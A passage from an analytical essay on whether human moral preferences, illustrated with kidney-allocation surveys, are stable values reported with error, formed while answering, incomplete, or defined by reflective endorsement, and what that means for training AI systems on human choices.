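The other three pairs are more informative because each worded the same request in two ways. Across these pairs, 17% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Ratings for two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems averaged 80 and 65. Random error would not lower the average, so the wording probably influenced people's judgments. Ratings for two requests about finding weaknesses in an app averaged 48 and 49, although 22% of the paired ratings were more than 30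 points apart. That looks more like random variation, unless the wording pushed different people in opposite directions.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that leaving out the more inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful in 18.6% of cases. Here they use "inconsistent" in a different sense, based on how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who rated a mild privacy question 10 and a dangerous one 90 could therefore count as inconsistent, even though the two questions differ in how harmful they are.

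The size of the effect is unclear too. In simulated panels of five raters, using only the more consistent half of the raters reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests in PluriHarms (about 11%), and using only the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The published number may come from adding the two, which gives 28 requests, or 18.7%.

The more consistent half also gave harsher ratings, by 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency is associated with leniency, but the scale's upper limit could produce some of this link. Suppose a lenient man rates five requests about child abuse 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. A stricter woman would rate each of them 30 points higher, but the scale stops at 100, so she gives 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100. Her ratings have a variance of 64 and his have a variance of 200, although she judged the requests no more consistently than he did.

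Comparing her with random sets of her own ratings corrects for the ceiling's effect only if the ceiling compresses those sets equally, and it probably compresses ratings on the most serious themes more. The bottom of the scale should have the opposite effect on harmless requests. For example, two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives averaged 6 out of 100, and only 5% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Which end of the scale matters more depends on the mix of requests, and the paper does not test this. If the ceiling explains much of the link, leaving out "inconsistent" raters mostly means leaving out lenient ones, which would be bound to change some verdicts.

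### When a tendency counts as a preference

Someone who trains AI systems on people's choices could accept that people form preferences as they answer and still see no problem. If the woman chooses A in 75% of the situations where someone might ask her, she has a weak preference for A, however she arrives at each answer. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences. They make exceptions for people who have no opinion and for answers that depend on irrelevant features, such as wording or order.

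This reply brings the constructed view very close to the view that she has a stable value and reports it with error. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 1.1 for A gives a 75% chance of choosing A. She would have the same chance of choosing A if three quarters of the considerations she holds favoured it and one came to mind each time she answered. Zaller and Feldman point out that their theory predicts the wide fluctuation around a stable average that Achen and others had found in people's answers.

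The effects of more careful thought do not separate the two views, since it should reduce errors if values are stable and bring more considerations to mind if preferences are formed while answering. The finding that question order affects ambivalent people most is also less decisive than it looks, because a defender of stable values can predict it by allowing that an earlier question pushes people toward one option. Suppose the earlier question adds 0.5 to A's lead. Someone for whom A had no lead goes from a 50% chance of choosing A to 62%, while someone for whom A's lead was 4 goes only from 98% to 99%.

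The views do differ on the other 25% of her answers. If she has a stable value that favours A, choosing B is a mistake, and she should want to take it back when someone points it out. If she bases each answer on a sample of considerations, choosing B expresses something she cares about, just as choosing A does, and she might stand by both answers.

They also disagree about what the 75% measures. Suppose she chooses A 90% of the time when the list begins with years of life, and 60% of the time when it begins with waiting time. A survey that uses both orders equally will give 75%, and one that always begins with years of life will give 90%. A defender of stable values has to say that at least one order distorts her preference. On the constructed view, there may be no undistorted preference, and the percentage depends partly on the survey's design.

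Averaging over the two orders is sensible because hardly anyone thinks the order of a list should decide who gets a kidney. Averaging over the two methods is much less sensible for the road safety programmes, where 67% favoured saving more lives when asked one way and 4% when asked the other, because the average of about 35% would not describe anyone's view.

Some effects of context occur because people's beliefs change, not because they form their preferences while answering. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, found that people's preferences about an AI agent's behaviour changed when the researchers influenced their beliefs about its abilities. A person might want a skilled self-driving car to take the short road along a cliff and a clumsy one to take the long way round. Her answer would change with her belief about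 the car, even though she valued speed and safety the same as before.

The reply therefore works best when a tendency survives changes that people themselves consider irrelevant. The kidney studies offer some evidence of this, since people mostly kept to their usual answers on the hard pairs even though Boerstler and colleagues varied the layout. But the participants only chose between patients. If they had also been asked how many years of waiting make up for one year of life, their numbers might have implied different choices, as happened with road safety.

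## The view that values conflict and leave some choices unranked

People can also lack a ranking of the options after thinking hard about a question. Suppose the woman in the kidney survey has advised on transplant policy for years. She is sure that years of life and years of waiting both matter, and the order in which the patients are listed would not sway her. She may still find that these values do not settle whether A or B should get the kidney. On this view, her values are definite and stable, but they leave some pairs of options unranked. She named A on Monday and B on Thursday because the survey required a name. She made no mistake on either day, and her values did not change.

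### Several values without a common scale

The view draws on value pluralism. In its stronger form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism*, there are several basic values and no single value that includes all the others. In its weaker form, people choose between several values, but each matters only because it contributes to something more basic, such as happiness. If waiting time and years of life mattered only because they affect happiness, the woman could in principle ask which transplant would produce more of it. If both are basic, she may have nothing further to compare. But pluralism does not guarantee unranked options, since someone could have several basic values and a fixed rate of exchange between them.

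The philosopher Isaac Levi and the economist Amartya Sen argued that a person can choose reasonably while such a conflict remains unresolved. Levi would let her choose any option that is best under at least one weighting she still considers acceptable. Sen would let her choose any option as long as she doesn't prefer another to it.

With two patients these rules agree, but with three they can differ. Suppose A scores 10 for benefit and 0 for need, B scores 0 for benefit and 10 for need, and C scores 4 for both. If the woman accepts every possible weighting, she ranks C neither above nor below the others, so Sen's rule permits C. Levi's rule does not permit C, because no weighting puts it first. If the two weights add up to 1, C always scores 4, and at least one of A and B scores 5 or more.

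### A set of weightings

Economists can represent unranked options by giving a person a set of utility functions instead of one. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, use this rule:

A is at least as good as B for her if and only if u(A) ≥ u(B) for every u in her set

She prefers A if at least one function also puts A strictly higher. If some functions put A higher and others put B higher, she does not rank the two options. When the options are lotteries, u is each lottery's expected utility.

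Standard utility theory assumes completeness, meaning that people rank every pair of options. Dubra and colleagues drop this assumption and keep two others. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery does not change which one a person prefers. Continuity means, roughly, that tiny changes to the lotteries do not make preferences jump. Dubra and colleagues prove that, given a technical condition on the prizes, a person's preferences satisfy these two assumptions exactly when some set of utility functions represents those preferences.

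In the running example, A would gain 20 years of life and has waited 2, while B would gain 10 and has waited 7. Suppose the woman accepts two weightings, one that stresses benefit and one that stresses need.

| | Benefit weighting | Need weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a year of life gained | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Value of a year of waiting | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| A's lead over B | 0.85 | −0.60 |

The weightings disagree, so she does not rank the patients. But she has firm views about many similar pairs. Both weightings would favour A if A would gain more than 35 years, and B if A would gain less than about 13 years.

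Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, had instead looked for a single function that agrees with every preference the person does have. One such function is the average of the woman's two weightings, which gives A a lead of 0.125 although she does not rank A above B. Dubra and colleagues point out that nobody could recover her real preferences from such a function, which has to rank or tie every pair, as Bradley–Terry scores do. Given that lead, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that she will choose A 53% of the time, as it would for someone who slightly prefers A and often makes mistakes.

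### The small-improvement test

An example from the philosopher Joseph Raz suggests how to tell unranked options from equally good ones. He imagined someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, neither of which seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be. Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, R. Duncan Luce published a version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

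We can apply the same test to the kidney patients. Let A+ be a patient exactly like A who would gain 21 years instead of 20. A+ scores higher than A on both of the woman's weightings, so if she thought A and B were equal, she should choose A+ over B. But A+ scores 0.97 higher than B on her benefit weighting and 0.56 lower on her need weighting, so she still does not rank them.

Suppose she chooses A over B half the time, so that their Bradley–Terry scores are equal, and some improvement adds 0.5 to A's score. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, she will then choose the improved patient about 62% of the time, whether the alternative is B or the original A. Someone with unranked options could choose the improved patient over the original A every time but over B only half the time. In ten choices between the improved patient and B, the two predictions differ by only about one choice. In ten choices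 between the improved patient and the original A, they differ by about four, so a researcher should include that comparison too.

A result like this would count against both equality and the simple formula, but it would not show that her values leave the patients unranked. She would answer the same way if one of the two weightings came to mind at random each time, as Zaller and Feldman's theory suggests. She might also believe that one patient has the stronger claim but not know which, and learning that A would gain another year might not remove that doubt.

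Other philosophers say that "better" is vague, like "bald", so it can be indeterminate which of two careers is better. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) treats incompleteness and indeterminacy as the two standard interpretations of Raz's example.

Chang herself drew a different conclusion. In *The possibility of parity* (2002), she argued that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative, and their creativity differs too much in kind to be equal. But Chang thinks we can still compare them. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, gets slightly less creative at each step, and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. We can compare Mozart with the last sculptor, and she thinks a small difference in creativity cannot make a comparison impossible,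 so we can compare Mozart with Michelangelo too. The argument may fail, because similar reasoning would show that nobody can go bald by losing one hair at a time.

Parity concerns how good the options are, whereas incomplete preferences concern what a person prefers. Wlodek Rabinowicz connects the two by saying that options are on a par when it is reasonable to prefer either. If he is right and the patients are on a par, the woman could reasonably have preferred A on Monday and B on Thursday. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang argues that giving each option a range of values cannot represent parity, so at least some formal models of unranked options fail to capture it.

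### Choosing differently on purpose

If mistakes or changing moods cause people to reverse their answers, the reversals should stop when people knowingly answer the same question three times in a row. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested this with lotteries for money. They told participants that each question would appear three times in a row, and paid them for one choice picked at random from the whole experiment. Even so, 71% of participants varied their answers to at least one question. When the repetitions were far apart and unannounced, 90% did.

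People varied their answers almost only when neither lottery was clearly better. On some questions they could pay a small fee to let a simulated coin decide, and 29% did so at least once. In a questionnaire afterwards, most of those who varied their answers said they did so deliberately, often to spread their risk. In a separate short experiment about dividing money between participants, which is closer to a moral choice, 42% varied their answers.

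Agranov and Ortoleva concede that people's tastes could still have changed randomly between questions. But the results, together with the coin tosses and the questionnaire, are good evidence that some reversals are intentional.

They are weaker evidence that people leave options unranked. Agranov and Ortoleva explain the behaviour with a model in which a person has several utility functions and judges each lottery by the one least favourable to it. In a simplified version, suppose the woman gives A 10 for benefit and 4 for need, and gives B 4 for benefit and 10 for need. Each patient's worse score is 4. A coin toss between them averages 7 on both, so she prefers the coin. Her values conflict, but this rule ranks every option, including the coin. Someone can therefore randomise on purpose and still have complete preferences.

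Results from later experiments differ on how much conflict explains. In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) again found that people varied their answers. Conflicts between prominent features of the lotteries, such as the chances of extreme outcomes, helped to predict this variation, but difficulty and mental load did not account for it. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to separate three explanations of why people choose a mixture of options. Random variation in choice accounted for most cases, and incomplete preferences for only a small share.

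### Flipping a coin for a kidney

Most surveys about kidney patients do not let people refuse to choose. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, gave 62 people the option of flipping a coin for each of 15 pairs of patients, while another 60 had to pick one. Those who could flip a coin did so in 30% of their answers.

If people flip a coin only when they find the patients equal, they should split evenly when they have to choose. The more popular patient in each pair would then have received about 77% of the choices from the people who had no coin, but actually received 83%. Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have flipped a coin chose the more popular patient about 71% of the time when they had to pick.

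But people may toss a coin even when their values do not conflict. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most flipped a coin when that was an option. Any weighting that counts drinking against a patient favours the lighter drinker, so conflict over how to weigh the patients' features cannot explain the coin tosses. Many people probably thought one drink a week was too small a difference to decide who gets a kidney, or did not want to be responsible for the decision.

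McElfresh and colleagues then compared models of indecision on the answers of 106 other people who had flipped a coin at least once in 40 choices. They fitted each model to half of each person's answers and tested it on the other half.

| When the model expects a coin flip | People it fitted best |
|---|---|
| The patients' scores are close | 29 |
| Both patients have high scores | 22 |
| The patients' scores are far apart | 11 |
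| Both patients have low scores | 8 |
| Neither patient is clearly better on every feature | 0 |

A small neural network, which does not explain why people flip, fitted another 30 people best, and two simpler models fitted the remaining six. The conflict model, in the last row, did not fit anyone best. This counts against the view less than it seems to, because the model is extreme. The woman with two weightings would choose A without hesitation if A stood to gain 40 years, even though B has waited longer, but the conflict model would usually predict that she chooses at random. Nobody tested a model in which people accept a limited range of weightings.

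The twenty interviews in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* show how people choose when they are torn. The interviewers asked members of the public to choose between pairs of patients and explain their reasons. One participant chose a patient and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Another could not decide and used years of life to choose. A third thought the advantages cancelled out and used waiting time instead. Someone who gave the patients points reached a tie and broke it using the most important feature.

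Most participants said they gave the features different weights, but they could say only which weighed more, not by how much. We would expect this if people accept a range of weightings, but they may instead have had exact weights that they could not put into numbers. Six of the twenty were unsure of their decisions, and some wanted more information, which suggests ignorance more than conflict. While explaining their reasons, four changed their minds about whether a feature mattered, which fits the view that people form preferences as they answer.

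### Language models and the coin

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (*Who Gets the Kidney?*, 2025) offered the coin flip to several language models from 2024 and 2025. The models chose it much less often than people did. They still tended to pick a patient when the coin flip was replaced with other ways of not choosing, such as saying that both patients deserved the kidney or asking for more information.

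The researchers then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. These models began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. The prompts described the patients but not the person deciding, so the models had no information about who was likely to flip. Their errors therefore don't show that they failed to identify hard cases.

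### Losing out through a series of trades

Some philosophers argue that incomplete preferences are irrational because people who have them can be exploited through a series of trades. Suppose the woman has assigned the kidney to A+. An administrator suggests B instead, and she agrees because she does not prefer A+ to B. The administrator then suggests A, and she agrees because she does not prefer B to A. The kidney now goes to someone who would gain 20 years instead of an otherwise identical person who would gain 21. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends such arguments as compelling support for completeness.

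She can avoid this loss if she remembers that she passed over A+ and refuses to give the kidney to anyone she ranks below A+. She then stops at B. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that trading arguments are not mathematical proofs and that the argument for completeness depends on an assumption that is probably false.

She now keeps B and refuses A, but her refusal depends on having passed over A+. If the choice had been between A and B from the start, she could have picked either. A critic can object that she now acts as if she preferred B to A, and so has acquired the ranking she claimed to lack. But if she had that preference, she would choose B in both situations.

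The dispute is then whether a rational person may consider options that are no longer available. Doing so seems reasonable here, because she loses nothing by it and avoids a result that is worse on both her weightings. In any case, the argument concerns how people ought to be. It does not show that they are that way, just as losing money through careless mistakes does not show that people never make them.

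### What a forced choice reveals

If the woman picks A while feeling torn, that does not necessarily mean she has ranked the patients. She may pick A because she thinks it would be worse to waste the kidney. Sen answered the objection that choosing implies ranking with the old story of Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks because it cannot decide between them. A sensible ass would eat from one of them, since either is better than starving, but an observer would be wrong to infer that it thought that haystack at least as good as the other.

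The objection is harder to answer when someone chooses repeatedly. The people Boerstler and colleagues studied mostly kept to their usual answers, even on the hard pairs of patients. If their values had left those patients unranked and they had simply picked one each time, their choices should have split much more evenly.

A defender can reply that people use tie-breakers. Levi allowed a person to bring in a further consideration when her main values left several options open. The participant who went by years of life when undecided might do so every time, and so be perfectly consistent. Steady answers are therefore compatible with unranked values, but the view no longer predicts how often anyone will reverse an answer unless it also specifies how people pick. It could apply both to someone who weighs many features and keeps wavering and to someone who never wavers because she always uses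 the same tie-breaker.

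## The view that a person's values are what she would endorse on reflection

The woman in the kidney survey could be wrong about what she values even if she never contradicted herself. Suppose she picks A in all ten sessions but has never thought about what seven years on a waiting list involve. If she would favour B after thinking it through, many philosophers would conclude that B fits her values better, and that her ten answers were consistent but poor evidence of those values.

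Her conflicting answers on Monday and Thursday are also fallible evidence about her values, and how much each one counts depends on the conditions in which she gave it. An answer she gave after talking to a transplant doctor would count for more than one she gave in ten seconds at the end of a long day. Averaging answers is no substitute for reflection, because it doesn't correct for ignorance that all the answers share.

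This view requires only that there be a fact about what the woman would come to endorse. It doesn't require that she already have a finished ranking of the patients, which was the claim Infante and colleagues attacked. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, attributes the view's appeal to two intuitions. One is that what is good for a person should depend on her own motivations, since otherwise it is unclear why she should take an interest in it. The other is that informed motivations seem better than uninformed ones.

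### Versions of the view

John Rawls described the method of reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that a person starts from her considered judgments, those she makes in circumstances suited to moral thinking. She then looks for general principles that would explain those judgments and extend them to new cases. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she can revise either. In a passage quoted in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls observes that someone who meets an appealing theory "may well revise his judgments to conform to its principles". In a narrow equilibrium, her judgments fit a set of principles. To reach a wide one, she must also consider rival principles and the arguments for them.

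Rawls wanted people to start from judgments they hold with confidence, so the woman should probably set aside both her answers about A and B and begin with the easy pairs of patients. But a weighting that stresses benefit and one that stresses need, like those described earlier, might both fit every pair she is sure about and still disagree about A and B. She would then need a further argument to choose between them, perhaps about whether the transplant list is really a queue. Rawls did not assume that anyone would ever reach an equilibrium, or that there is only one.

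Richard Brandt and Peter Railton relied on information more than on principles. In 1979, Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. But someone who doesn't know when a film starts can sensibly want to look it up, while a fully informed version of her would have no such desire because she would already know. Railton's 1986 version avoids this problem by asking what the informed self would want the actual self to want. Rosati (1995) named such theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts. They are theories of what is good for a person, so applying them to the kidney question means extending them to what the woman's informed self would want her to choose for other people.

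Lewis, in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), defines a value of any kind as something we would tend to value under ideal conditions. He takes valuing something to mean wanting to want it, and conditions to be ideal when we are as fully acquainted with it in imagination as possible. On this definition, the woman would have to imagine as fully as she can what it is like to wait seven years and what it is like to gain ten, and then notice which concerns she wants to have.

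Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, turned the idea into a proposal for what a very powerful AI system should aim at. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but in Yudkowsky's terms his "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. The AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. It would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

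Yudkowsky names three ways such an extrapolation can become unreliable. "Spread" means the result is unpredictable, as when the woman might come to favour either patient depending on small accidents. "Muddle" means she contradicts herself, perhaps regretting her choice whether she picks A or B. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. When spread and muddle are too high, the AI should leave the question open or call a programmer rather than guess. Yudkowsky declared parts of the essay obsolete two days after writing it, but these three terms are still useful for describing what can go wrong.

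### Reflecting on the two patients

Suppose a developer builds a program to help the woman reflect. The developer first has to decide what she should learn. Survival forecasts alone may not give her the vivid understanding that Brandt and Lewis wanted, so the developer also arranges for her to talk to a man who has spent seven years on dialysis and to a woman whose transplant gave her twenty more years with her children.

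An example with invented numbers shows why the order could matter. A year of life is worth 0.12 to her throughout, so A's ten extra years are worth 1.20. She initially gives a year of waiting a weight of 0.07, and will switch to B if this weight rises above 0.24. Each conversation moves the weight halfway from its current value to a new figure, which is 0.45 for the man on dialysis and 0.05 for the transplant recipient.

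| Order of conversations | Weight of a year's waiting after the first | After the second | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis patient, then recipient | 0.26 | 0.155 | 0.425 |
| Recipient, then dialysis patient | 0.06 | 0.255 | −0.075 |

She hears the same two people in both cases, but chooses A after the first order and B after the second. If she keeps talking to them in turn, the weight ends up alternating between about 0.32 after each talk with the man and 0.18 after each talk with the recipient, so her choice still depends on when the developer stops the talks.

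People don't necessarily reflect this way. If she counted every conversation equally, however long ago it was, the weight would settle near 0.25 in either order, and she would narrowly favour B. But the developer could still change the result by choosing the speakers. If she heard from two recipients for every dialysis patient, the weight would settle near 0.18 and she would favour A.

The developer could leave these decisions to her, but she may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about the patients. She might want to hear from patients because their experience is relevant, but worry that the most moving speaker will sway her. Asking which procedure she would choose after reflecting is circular, because someone must first decide how she should reflect on that. Her approval of the procedure afterwards isn't enough either, because people who have joined a cult often approve of how they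 came to join it.

### Is there one informed point of view?

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the full-information approach is unworkable. In an essay on the forum LessWrong, the user crazy88 and a co-author set out four of his objections and considered whether they also apply to Yudkowsky's proposal.

One problem with this view is that a person's outlook changes over time, so she has many informed selves who may give conflicting advice. Picking one of them seems arbitrary, and combining them requires some way to weigh their views.

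Two others concern experience. Sobel thinks people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. An informed adviser might therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like living it, and the process might drive the adviser mad.

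Finally, an adviser used to near-perfect knowledge might see the ordinary person's life much as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's more general complaint that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

Rosati's objections are similar. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, divides them into two. First, the adviser may not care about the same things as the person she advises. An adviser needs empathy to understand how a tactless woman's remarks hurt her friends, but if the woman has no empathy, the adviser's wishes may not matter to her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it. Second, an adviser able to fully appreciate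 both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness would have to be so changeable that she would have no settled personality on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati raises difficulties for such an adviser without showing that one is impossible.

These objections are about a person's own good, but the ones about experience also apply to the kidney choice. To compare B's wait with A's extra years as they would experience them, the woman would need to know what it is like to be a tired man in his seventh year of dialysis and a grandmother who expected to die at fifty. If each experience would change what she cares about, it is unclear whose values the comparison would reflect.

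The view also leaves a puzzle about why we should idealise at all. We check that a thermometer works because the temperature doesn't depend on what the thermometer shows. If the woman's values depend only on her own attitudes, there seems to be nothing for her informed attitudes to be more accurate about. The natural answer is that she already cares whether her choice rests on ignorance, just as Fred cares about the diamond and not about box A. This answer works well for misprints and false forecasts, but less well for the order of the conversations, because there is no fact about which order is correct.

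### Replies, and living with disagreement

The most direct reply is to require the adviser to know less. Norlin suggests that "full information" could mean everything the person herself is capable of knowing. The woman could then hear from patients without living their lives, and she would probably recognise the resulting adviser. But this doesn't remove the problem of order, which arose in the example after only two conversations.

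Crazy88 and the co-author discuss another reply, based on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A computer would simulate many versions of the woman, starting at different times in her life and developing in different ways, and these versions would vote and trade with one another. Versions that disagree would each get a say, and nobody would have to live several lives and forget them. But this doesn't clearly answer the worry that the advisers might think her better off dead. The developer also has to decide which versions to include and how they vote. If 60 of them mildly favour B and 40 strongly favour A, B gets the kidney in a simple vote, but A might get it if the versions can trade.

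The essay also points out that Yudkowsky's proposal does not have to be as accurate as Brandt's or Railton's. Brandt and Railton wanted to define what is good for a person, so their definitions have to give the right answer in every case. Yudkowsky wanted a way for an AI system to learn enough about what people value to avoid disaster. That seems a fair defence, but a method can be approximately right only if there is a right answer to approximate, and it is hard to say what that answer would be when two equally good procedures lead to opposite conclusions.

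I think the best reply is to accept that some questions about the woman's values have no answer. Her values would then be whatever all reasonable procedures agree on. In the invented example, the procedures ended with weights for a year of waiting between 0.155 and about 0.32, so they disagree about A and B. But they would all favour A if A stood to gain 24 years instead of 20. They would surely also agree that the order of items on the screen should not decide who gets a kidney. The result is a partial ranking, much like the one a set of weightings gives someone with incomplete preferences.

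Someone still has to decide which procedures are reasonable. Hypnosis is not, but living on a dialysis ward for a month might be. Each procedure the developer adds can only reduce the number of pairs on which all the procedures yield the same result. This seems tolerable as long as the results still match in the clear cases. For unclear cases, Yudkowsky sensibly suggests trusting distant versions of ourselves more when they warn against something than when they recommend something we cannot understand.

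Agreement between different people is harder to reach. Lewis's definition refers to what "we" would value, but people might not converge, which Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls a recurring problem for such theories. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modeled a community whose members all use Rawls's method. Every member was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but the community seldom settled on a small number of them. If real communities behave like the model, an AI system that acted only on shared conclusions might have few to act on.

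### Do people want to be consistent?

No experiment can put people through ideal reflection, but experimenters can show people their inconsistencies and see what they do. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. The participants first decided which of several rules they wanted used to make choices for them. They then answered 33 questions about lotteries for money, which the researchers had picked because people often break the rules when answering them. Finally, they saw each rule they had adopted and then broken, next to the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. Any of these decisions could determine their pay.

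One rule was that a person who chooses one lottery over another should do so every time. About 85% of participants adopted this rule, and 46% of those then broke it. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 79% of these 52 cases and left the conflict alone in 13%. Nobody simply dropped the rule. Across the six main rules, participants changed their choices in 47% of the 468 conflicts, dropped the rule in 13%, and left the conflict alone in 37%.

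Participants did not just agree to whatever rule they saw. The researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, such as always switching to the other lottery, and only about 11% of people accepted these. When people settled a conflict between their choices and one of the main rules, they changed their choices 79% of the time, compared with 36% for the opposite rules.

This is good evidence that many people regard their own reversals as something to correct, as they should if the reversals are errors. Caltech quotes Nielsen as saying economists now need to consider the principles people like as well as what they choose. Sprenger (2026) lists choice reversals and broken axioms among the signs economists use to identify choices a person could improve.

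But a person who wants to be consistent still has to decide which answer to keep. The woman could satisfy the rule by choosing A twice or B twice. The result also fits poorly with the experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva, in which most people varied their answers even when they knew the question was the same. Nielsen and Rehbeck acknowledge that their experiment cannot identify people who are indifferent or who like to randomise.

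Their follow-up with 500 people online is less encouraging. It tested only the independence rule about mixed lotteries, which Dubra and colleagues assumed in their work on incomplete preferences. When people broke this rule, 31% changed their choices and 24% dropped the rule. When they broke the opposite rule, 31% changed their choices and 22% dropped it, so people were just as willing to change their choices to fit a bad rule they had adopted. People with low scores on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to change their choices than to drop the independence rule (36% against 17%), while those with high scores were about equally likely to do either (27% against 30%). Some participants who became consistent may therefore have been deferring to the rule on the screen more than thinking about it.

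### Philosophers and the order of cases

Moral philosophers should be good at reflecting on moral cases because their work involves doing so. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one case, someone diverts a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five. In another, someone saves the five by pushing a hiker in front of the boxcar or dropping him through a trapdoor. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from morally good to morally bad.

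Among participants who read about diverting the boxcar first, 24% gave the same rating to diverting it and to pushing a person into its path. Among those who read about pushing first, 45% did. For professors specialising in ethics, the corresponding figures were 26% and 56%, which include responses to the trapdoor version. The order of the cases affected philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion no less than it affected other philosophers.

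Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to different versions of the case. They also had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They typically spent 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the others. The extra thought made some difference to their judgments, since only 39% of them rated the two acts the same, compared with 54% of the others. But the order of the cases affected them just as much as it affected the others.

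The wording of the options also affected participants' answers. Participants chose between a programme with a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected number of deaths. Among philosophers, 79% preferred the gamble when the options described how many people would die, but 32% did when they described how many would be saved. Reflection did not reduce this difference either.

This is a problem for Rawls's method if the principles meant to correct people's judgments also depend on the order of the cases. An earlier study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), found that order affected which principles philosophers endorsed. Between 46% and 62% accepted that it is worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect, depending on the order. The 2015 study, where the figures were 59% and 62%, did not reproduce this effect. The effect of order on judgments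 about cases seems more secure. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed it.

Still, a minute or two of thought is far from what Rawls had in mind. Participants also rated the cases one after another, and the researchers did not ask them to compare their two ratings. Some might have changed one of them if asked whether they really wanted to treat the cases differently.

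A better test for the kidney surveys would combine the two designs. Researchers could show people their conflicting answers, ask which they want to keep and why, and ask again a month later. They would need to vary which answer appears first. They should also show some people a false record of their answers, because Hall and colleagues found that many people will defend an opinion they never gave if it is presented as their own.

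### What agreement after reflection would show

Suppose the woman came to favour B whichever conversation came first, however long she spent and whichever fair-minded person ran the process. This would be strong evidence that she has a definite value to find, at least in the sense Brandt and Lewis cared about. If B was also her most frequent answer in the survey, that would support the view that people report stable values with error. If she had usually chosen A, averaging her answers would have recovered the wrong value. But even complete agreement would not show that she valued B's claim more highly before she reflected. She might have formed the preference during the process, as Slovic thought people often do, and been bound to form the same one each time.

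If she instead favoured A after one order and B after another, and was confident each time, the process would seem to be forming her preference. If every procedure left her convinced that neither patient had the stronger claim, and that their claims were not equal either, that would be better evidence of incomplete preferences than anything in the existing surveys. If every procedure led to A this year and B in five years, with the same facts available, it would be natural to conclude that her values had changed.

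In practice, nobody can run this test on one woman. Once she has talked to the man on dialysis, she cannot go back and meet the transplant recipient first. Researchers can give different orders to different groups, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman did, and learn whether the order matters on average. If the groups differ, some people's conclusions must depend on the order, but the researchers will not know whether hers does. If the groups agree, the order may still have moved some people towards A and about as many towards B.

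## Whether repeated answers can tell lasting change from error

Researchers can ask the woman in the kidney survey the same question a third time. Sociologists do this on a large scale in panel surveys, where they interview the same people in several rounds, or waves, usually a year or more apart. The pattern of answers over three waves gives some evidence of how many changes last.

### Why two answers are not enough

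Suppose 1,000 people say whether waiting time should count when hospitals allocate kidneys, and answer the same question again two years later. Suppose also that 410 say yes both times, 410 say no both times, and 180 switch, 90 in each direction.

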